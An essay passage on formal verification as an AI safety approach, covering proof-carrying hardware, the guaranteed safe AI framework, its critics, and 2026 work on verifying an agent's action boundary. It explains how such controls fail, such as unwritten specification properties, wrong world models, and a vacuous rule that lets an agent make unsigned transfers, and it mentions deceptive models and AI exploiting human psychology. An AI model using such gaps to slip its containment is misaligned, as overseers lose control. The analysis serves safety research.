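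They want to build Schumann's division of labour into equipment around the world. An AI may write a program and a proof of its safety, but not the proof checker, which can be as short as 300 lines. Secure hardware, which they call a provable contract, checks the proof before anything happens. A DNA synthesiser would reject an order that came without a proof, and a graphics processor would not run an uncertified program. In the Future of Life Institute podcast *Steve Omohundro on Provably Safe AGI*, Omohundro explains that they want a proof that what a language model proposes to do is safe, and don't plan to prove anything about the model itself. Even a deceptive model can supply the proof, because the checker will reject a false one.

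That is a real advantage, but in their examples they underestimate how hard it is to write a specification. They think it is quite easy to state formally that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials. A login program that compares a password letter by letter and stops at the first wrong one satisfies that specification. But an attacker who can measure how long each refusal takes can find the letters one at a time and then log in with valid credentials, which the specification allows. For eight lower-case letters, this takes at most 208 guesses instead of 209 billion.

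Their claim that proof is the only path rests on Gödel's completeness theorem, which says that a statement true in every model of a theory has a proof in that theory. Since a computer has finitely many states, they reason, if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, and a powerful AI may find it. The reasoning holds for a finite machine, but a computer with one gigabyte of memory has about 2 to the power of eight billion states, and the only proof might be to check every one. A system can therefore be safe even though nobody will ever find the proof. Like Millen's proof, the argument also covers only the property that somebody wrote down.

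### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and 15 colleagues, including Tegmark and Omohundro, present a broader version in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). They accept bounds on probability as well as proofs, and rank the possible forms of each component by how much safety they would provide.

| Component | Purpose | In Platzer's robot | Top of the scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | Predicts the effects of what the AI does | Equations of motion and a top speed for obstacles | No model, because the specification holds in every possible world |
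| Specification | Defines which effects are acceptable | The robot is standing still in any collision | Everything people might want in every context |
| Verifier | Shows that the AI meets the specification in the world model | KeYmaera | A proof short enough for people to read |

Like Yudkowsky, they doubt that a system that behaves well in tests will continue to do so in use. They also point out that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that better theory later reduced the rate to less than 0.4% per decade. The comparison supports using theory to calculate risks, but it is weaker support for formal proof, since bridge engineers also rely on load tests and generous safety margins.

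Their examples range in difficulty from an AI that translates C programs into Rust, with a proof that the new program does the same as the old one, to an AI that designs ways to stabilise the climate without harming the ecosystem. Even the requirements for translation can conflict, because the Rust program is also supposed to contain no security flaws and the C program may have some. The specification for a household robot includes "ensuring no harm comes to humans", which states the problem but does not solve it.

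Dalrymple and colleagues recognise that the world model may be wrong. If the chance of an error is at most ε at each of n steps, a policy proved safe in the model is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. An AI that takes one step a second takes about 31.5 million steps a year, so to guarantee a 99% chance of a safe year, ε must be no more than about 3 in 10 billion. Somebody has to justify that number, and nobody could have done so for the unverified robot that collided at a corner. The formula also doesn't cover errors in the specification.

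The same problem affects redundancy. If two sensors each miss one pedestrian in 1,000 and their failures are independent, both miss the same pedestrian one time in a million, as the paper's rule implies. But if half of each sensor's failures happen in fog that blinds both, both miss at least one pedestrian in 2,000.

### What the critics object to

Dickson (2024) argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules, and that even if they did, engineers could not collect accurate enough data about the starting conditions. Zac Hatfield-Dodds of Anthropic makes the point about biology in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He thinks proving biological designs harmless would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

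The objection is decisive against some proposals but not others. Tegmark and Omohundro wanted an AI that designs molecules to release only those that are provably safe for humans, which would require biological knowledge that Hatfield-Dodds says nobody has. Dalrymple and colleagues admit that no one can deduce from physics alone whether a molecule is toxic. But a synthesiser that provably refuses every sequence on a given list requires no biological knowledge, although someone still has to decide what belongs on the list.

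*On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes an older and less troubling doubt from the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who feared that a proof based on current physics might lose its relevance when physicists revise their theories. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that present theories are accurate enough within known limits, and that the specification can require the system to stay within those limits. New physics is also a more remote danger than ordinary hazards such as a wet floor.

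They answer the general complaint that the world is too complex to model by arguing that an AI able to carry out dangerous plans reliably would show that accurate models are possible. This doesn't follow, because an AI needs only one plan that works, while a proof has to cover everything that might go wrong. The AI's knowledge may also be spread through a neural network that nobody can audit. Their better answer is that every argument for safety depends on beliefs about the world, and modelling at least makes those beliefs explicit so that others can challenge them.

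People are harder to model than physics. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest giving the verifier a set of possible behaviours for each person and requiring the AI to be safe for all of them. This works for the robot, which stays safe whichever way a pedestrian walks. For a chatbot, if the set includes everything a reader might do after seeing an answer, the verifier will reject almost everything, because some reader will misuse nearly any answer. With a smaller set, somebody has to justify leaving behaviours out. A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a reply to Dickson and Hatfield-Dodds, asked how anyone could produce such a set for human psychology. The question is especially awkward for the reply, which offers the approach for AI systems that may be able to exploit human psychology.

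The guarantee holds only while the world model is right, and a monitor can detect when it isn't, as ModelPlex does for the robot. Another critic in the discussion misunderstood this and considered it pointless to plan for monitoring a system that has a guarantee. That confusion is understandable given a name like "guaranteed safe". The *Provably Safe AI* and *Guaranteed Safe AI* proposals would cause less of it if they had avoided such wording, as MIRI's staff were trying to do by 2013 with the phrase "provably Friendly".

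### Progress to 2026

Tegmark describes an early result in a talk, *Provably Safe AI*. His group trained a neural network to add numbers, used a program to extract its method as Python code, and proved in Dafny that the code adds any numbers correctly. He calls it a toy example, but also takes it as a sign that the law could require safety bounds for advanced AI. Addition is weak evidence for that, because people knew what addition was before they trained the network and so could write the specification.

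Dalrymple has pursued the larger programme at ARIA, a British government agency that funds ambitious research. Dalrymple's *Mathematics for Safe AI* argues for starting work on scientific world models now so that proofs can use them later. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) judged that techniques of this kind could not yet give strong assurance about how the most advanced AI systems behave, but recommended further work.

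*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) argues that any sound verification system has a limited capacity to describe things, and that individual cases can contain more information than it can handle, however fast the computer. So no single system can settle every case. Proofs about simple properties of complicated things are still possible. For example, a program can check whether a file contains a certain word even if the rest of the file is random.

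More practical work focuses on what an AI can do. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, recommends proving that an agent can operate only within approved systems and that limits on copying data out of them always hold. It says proof can secure substantial parts of a system without removing all risk, and expects code-writing AI to make this affordable on a larger scale. Hatfield-Dodds also broadly favours verified tools, but doesn't regard them as a substitute for work on the safety of the AI itself.

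*Containment Verification* (2026) proves properties of the boundary through which an AI agent acts, so the result holds whatever the agent is trying to do. A rule can refer to the type of an action, its details and the state of the system, but not to whether a message is truthful or manipulative, because the method deliberately ignores what the AI's output means. The proof also concerns a model of the software rather than the Python program that runs, so the paper recommends isolating the agent as well.

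The paper also reports a gap in its own checks. Part of a safety rule can be true only because it applies to nothing. Suppose a rule requires a manager's signature on every payment above £1,000, but the model records payments as "transfers". The model then contains no payments, so the rule holds, the verifier accepts the proof, and the agent can transfer any amount without a signature. The paper proposes checking, before the final verification, that the situation each rule describes can occur.
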